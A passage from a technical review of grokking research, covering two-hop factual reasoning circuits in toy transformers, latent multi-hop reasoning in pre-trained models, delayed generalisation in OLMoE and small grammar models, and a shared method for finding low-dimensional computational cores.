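Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and every fact links one entity to another through one of 200 relations. A two-step question consists of an entity and two relations. In their real-world illustration, "Barack, wife, born in" leads to Michelle and then to 1964. They call the middle entity, here Michelle, the bridge.

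The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, but only 95% of them also appeared in two-step questions. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. Wang and colleagues then tested the network on new combinations of the 95% and on combinations of isolated facts.

In the main experiment, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and up to that point it had answered at most 9.2% of the new combinations correctly. It became almost perfect on them after about 50 times as many steps. It never improved on the isolated facts, even after two million steps.

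Using the logit lens and patching, Wang and colleagues found that the grokked network works as follows:

1. The lower layers recall the first fact. By layer 5, the bridge is present at the position of the first relation, while the second relation waits at its own position.
2. The upper layers bring the two together, recall the second fact and produce the answer.

The logit lens could decode the bridge at layer 5 from the moment the network had fitted its training data, but patching the activation there barely affected the answer then. The effect grew only during grokking, so the bridge was decodable long before the network used it. Wang and colleagues infer that the network first memorised the answers to whole questions and later learned the second step in its upper layers.

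They explain the switch by how much each solution has to store. With 7.2 two-step training questions for each of the 38,000 non-isolated facts, memorising everything takes about 314,000 items. The two-step circuit needs at most 80,000, because it stores each fact no more than twice. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less. With 18 questions per fact, the difference in storage is larger, and the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not change the relative delay.

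The need to store facts twice also explains the failure on isolated facts. A direct question about Michelle's birth year uses the lower layers, but the second step of a two-step question uses the upper layers, which store only the facts that training required there. With isolated facts, the correct bridge still appeared at layer 5, but the network then failed to recall the second fact. Networks trained to compare two entities, for example by age, succeeded even on isolated facts, because they look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers.

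The two-step circuit is therefore less general than the Clock, because it works only for facts stored in the right place, while rotation works for any pair of numbers once every number has an angle. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar split between layers, with the bridge readable by layer 5 and the final answer becoming more probable in later layers.

### The same path without the delay

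Using the same weights at every depth is one remedy for the storage problem, because a fact learned for the first step is then also available for the second. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained such transformers on the same type of data. The networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, the bridge began to appear reliably in the middle layers for questions about isolated facts. Accuracy then rose gradually and levelled off after a million steps.

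He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each isolated fact with an ordinary one, in both the first and the second position. This left no fact isolated, though the test combinations were still new. The network answered them within 300,000 steps, and the bridge appeared in the middle layers in every correct case. The researchers conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same path, and that grokking only connects more facts to a path that already exists.

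The evidence for "the same path" comes from the logit lens alone. In Wang and colleagues' networks, the bridge entity could be read from the hidden states before it affected the answers, so activation patching would be a better test. The result still supports the practical conclusion that varied training questions can replace most of the extra training otherwise needed for generalisation.

A model can also show a grokking curve without forming the two-step circuit, which He and colleagues call "fake" grokking. When they added extra questions only for facts in the second position, test accuracy again rose late, but the correct bridge did not appear in the middle layers.

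To test transfer, they fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities. Networks with the circuit could often use a new fact in the first step immediately. When the new fact belonged in the second step, these networks found the right bridge but failed to complete that step. The layers share their weights, so the failure can't be due to the upper layers lacking the stored fact. Perhaps the network represents the bridge differently when it is an intermediate result than when it appears in a question, and has learned to recall the new fact only when the entity appears in a question. The "fake" grokked networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones in either step.

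### Pre-trained models that answer immediately

Testing pre-trained models on two-step questions is difficult because they may answer correctly without taking the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might guess correctly because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appeared together in its training text. The team therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have occurred together in that text.

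*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem altogether by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. This resembles the toy results, since an invented fact that the model has seen only on its own is like an isolated fact, while a natural fact has probably appeared in many contexts, including some where it served as a second step.

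With natural facts, newer models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Without any written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is still unreliable on some questions.

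The ability seems to need a great deal of training. A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, tested models with up to eight billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The models had to combine two of these sentences to give a birth year, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest runs did better than guessing, and 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. Because the facts were in the prompt rather than in the models' weights, storage in the wrong layers can't explain the difficulty.

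We can't tell from these scores how a model gets from the first fact to the second. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on language models found good evidence for the first step but not for the second, as their circuit would lead us to expect if the upper layers lack many facts. A stronger test would patch the bridge from one question into another, as Feucht and colleagues did with Llama's sums. If inserting Sweden into the question about Pelé made the model answer Stockholm, the model would be using the bridge. Testing models such as GPT-6 Astra on invented facts would also show whether their success extends to facts they have learned only in isolation.

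### Memorisation and benchmark scores in OLMoE

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking under these conditions in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights and public checkpoints. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward blocks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them.

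Li and colleagues used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and 10,000 training texts from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the cut-off for "low" separately for each area, so that 20% to 25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint.

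Working out when the model generalised took more work, because a partly trained model often can't follow a benchmark's instructions. Li and colleagues therefore lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. They dated each benchmark question to the point after which the model's answers stayed correct, allowing one later error. They then grouped texts and questions by date and paired the groups whose wording was most similar.

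In the four mathematical pairs that Li and colleagues show, the loss on the training texts levels off before accuracy on the questions jumps. The delay is longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking because the timing differs between groups of data.

The sharp jumps largely result from grouping together questions that become reliably correct at the same checkpoint, since their average accuracy has to jump there. The order of events is more informative, because nothing in the method forces the model to learn the texts before it can answer the questions. But solving a mathematical problem is harder than predicting the next word of a web page about mathematics, and this difference in difficulty would produce the same order.

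### Routes through the experts

To find out what changes inside the model during the delay, Li and colleagues recorded which experts handled each text. In each layer, they listed the experts with the largest routing weights until these made up 70% of the total, then joined the lists into one string per text. They measured the distance between two texts as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. A second measure, consistency, compares the experts that handle a text in neighbouring layers.

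The distance between texts rose early in training and fell after the model had memorised them. It fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. The distance between mathematical texts and code showed no steady trend, so the routes became more similar only within an area. Consistency rose in all four areas.

Both measures followed benchmark accuracy much more closely than the loss did. The table gives Pearson correlations across checkpoints.

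| | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between routes | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Consistency between layers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

(By the published formula, a lower consistency score means smoother routing, so these correlations presumably use the opposite sign.)

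Li and colleagues included only checkpoints from the start of the sustained rise in accuracy onward, which leaves very few. For common sense, they also report a rank correlation of 0.9747, the value five checkpoints give when two tie on one measure and the order is otherwise perfect. With so few points, any quantity that changes steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with rising accuracy, and the number of training steps might correlate as strongly as the routing measures. Comparing several models at the same stage of training would be a harder test.

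They also prove that simpler routing improves a bound on the error of a one-layer model. The proof assumes fixed routing, so it doesn't cover routing that changes during training.

### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the OLMoE study has no validation split and that its fine-tuning may have contributed to the delays. They used grammar to build a substitute for training and validation sets.

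Muckatira and colleagues tested models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and of which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, they picked out the shortest phrase that contains the error and the words needed to detect it, such as "this sketches". They called a pair exposed if either version of its phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise.

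The researchers trained small Llama-style models for 2,000 steps on web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They trained the main model, which has 60 million weights, three times. The delay in the table is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed ones.

| Construction | Example | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Delay in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
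| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, verb changes | Paula references / reference Robert | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, subject changes | The students / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past forms | The mushroom went / gone bad | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There" with raising | There is soon / willing to be a cat existing | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

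Muckatira and colleagues compared these delays with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. In all five constructions they included, the delay was longer than chance would explain in at least two runs. But this was a condition for inclusion, and they dropped a sixth construction that had no delay in any run, so the fairer count is five out of six.

Random splits also don't rule out word frequency as an explanation. Phrases that occur word for word in the training text tend to consist of common words, and a model probably learns the grammar of common words first, whether or not the exact phrase appears in its training text. Matching exposed and unexposed phrases for word frequency, or removing chosen phrases from the training text, would separate the two explanations. The definition of exposure also covers all 2,000 steps, so some exposed phrases may have appeared only after the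 model had reached 80%.

Several things changed inside the model at about the same time. The unexposed phrases became more predictable, mostly during the delay. Certain attention heads began to link the decisive word to its context, for example "sketch" to "this". For most constructions, a direction computed from exposed pairs became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in unexposed pairs. For the construction in which the subject changes, the direction stayed close to chance even though the model passed 80% accuracy in two runs, so this probe missed something the model was using. Muckatira and colleagues did not remove any of these structures to see whether accuracy fell.

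### Sentence structure in toy networks

The closest toy result also concerns grammar. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks such as turning statements into questions. "The cat will sleep" becomes a question if you move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because both are "will". In "The cat that can swim will sleep", the first auxiliary is "can", so only the second rule works. The training sentences fitted both rules, but the test sentences required the second, which depends on the sentence's structure.

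The networks soon handled new sentences of the kind they were trained on, but learned the structural rule much later. On question formation, average accuracy on the structural test was below 40% when performance on the familiar kind of sentence levelled off, and approached 90% by the end of training. Earlier researchers had stopped training when performance levelled off and concluded that transformers fail the structural test.

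Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones mostly failed. Murty and colleagues measured how well a tree of nested phrases could approximate each network's computation. This score was highest at the most successful depth, but weight size and attention sparsity did not identify that depth.

Both grammar studies find that performance on one type of sentence lags behind performance on another, but the lags differ in kind. The toy networks had to replace a rule that fit all their training data. Web text contains many sentences that rule out a wrong grammar, so the models in Muckatira and colleagues' study may have been extending one rule to less familiar words.

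### Grokking without repetition

These studies use "grokking", or an analogy with it, for several different sequences of events.

| Study | Comes first | Comes later | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Training equations | Other equations | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Training questions | New combinations of the same facts | Yes |
| Murty and colleagues | Familiar structures, including new sentences | New structures | Yes |
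| Li and colleagues | Low loss on selected texts | Benchmark questions | Hardly any |
| Muckatira and colleagues | Pairs with exposed phrases | Pairs with unexposed phrases | Hardly any |

Repetition matters because it lets a toy network memorise its examples before it learns a general method. In a single pass through the training data, a model's loss on a text can level off before it has trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that earlier work might have called it generalisation. What they call memorisation is therefore partly the ability to predict new text, and the delay is between two kinds of generalisation.

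The grammar models had not fitted their training text either. Their training loss was 7.59 at step 100, 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, so it was still falling when accuracy on unexposed pairs rose. If grokking requires a network to fit its training examples first, neither pre-training study clearly shows it. Muckatira and colleagues use the more accurate word "analogue" in their title. The number structure that Fu and colleagues tracked through a single pass rose smoothly, without any delay.

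The delay was also proportionally shorter. The unexposed pairs typically reached 80% after 600 to 1,100 steps, a few hundred steps after the exposed ones, whereas the two-step networks took about 50 times as long to generalise as to memorise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, similarly concludes that current studies have not shown that quantitative findings from grokking transfer directly to large-scale pre-training, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data. A formula for when a toy network will grok therefore can't be relied on to predict when a language model will acquire an ability.

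However, sudden changes do occur in pre-training. The review describes induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed last time. In one set of models, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became much better at using earlier context in the same period. When researchers changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. In another kind of language model, attention to grammatical relations formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing it delayed the improvement. As in grokking, a structure formed first and the behaviour followed. These experiments also intervened on the structure, which neither of the two pre-training studies above did. Their explanation doesn't require a memorised solution that the model later discards.

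### One method for toy and pre-trained networks

Most comparisons between toy and pre-trained networks use a different method for each. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applied one method to both. The method finds directions in which activations vary across prompts and to which the output is sensitive. If H contains the activations and J contains the sensitivities of the outputs to them, the strongest components of HJᵀ identify these directions, which Schiffman collectively calls a core. Schiffman tests the core by measuring performance when only the core is kept and again when only the core is removed.

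Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. Their cores became compact at about the time the networks grokked. Schiffman then fitted a matrix that describes how the core changes when the answer goes up by one, and after grokking this matrix was a set of rotations. The method recovered the circles without assuming waves. This would be useful in models such as Gemma, where Fourier features capture little of what controls the answer.

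With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the network eventually used nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies. Weight decay favours this spread because it penalises the squares of the weights. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four weights of 1/4 that together have the same effect add only 1/4. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small.

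Fourier concentration is an imperfect sign of grokking. A network that spreads its rotation over 26 frequencies still adds perfectly, but it would score lower on Zhang's measure, which counts only the five strongest Fourier terms. The concentrated spectra of the best-known toy networks may partly reflect when their training stopped.

Schiffman studied subject-verb agreement in six pre-trained models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. A single direction in the late layers was enough to preserve agreement, and removing it destroyed agreement. Reversing it made the models prefer the wrong verb form. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

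Muckatira and colleagues found that the differences between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more directions as their models learned. This need not conflict with Schiffman's result, because they measured everything that differs between the sentences, while Schiffman isolated the part that controls the verb.

Schiffman also examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to identify the repeated name and predict the other one. The task required two connected cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the prompt, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. A matrix fitted in one model to predict the second core from the first also worked fairly well in the others.

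Small subspaces thus control behaviour in both kinds of network, but the tasks and structures differ. The toy networks rotate through many answers, while agreement has only two, so a line is enough. Schiffman also did not follow the pre-trained models through training, so it is unknown whether their cores form suddenly. A direct comparison would apply the method to sums or month questions in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models.
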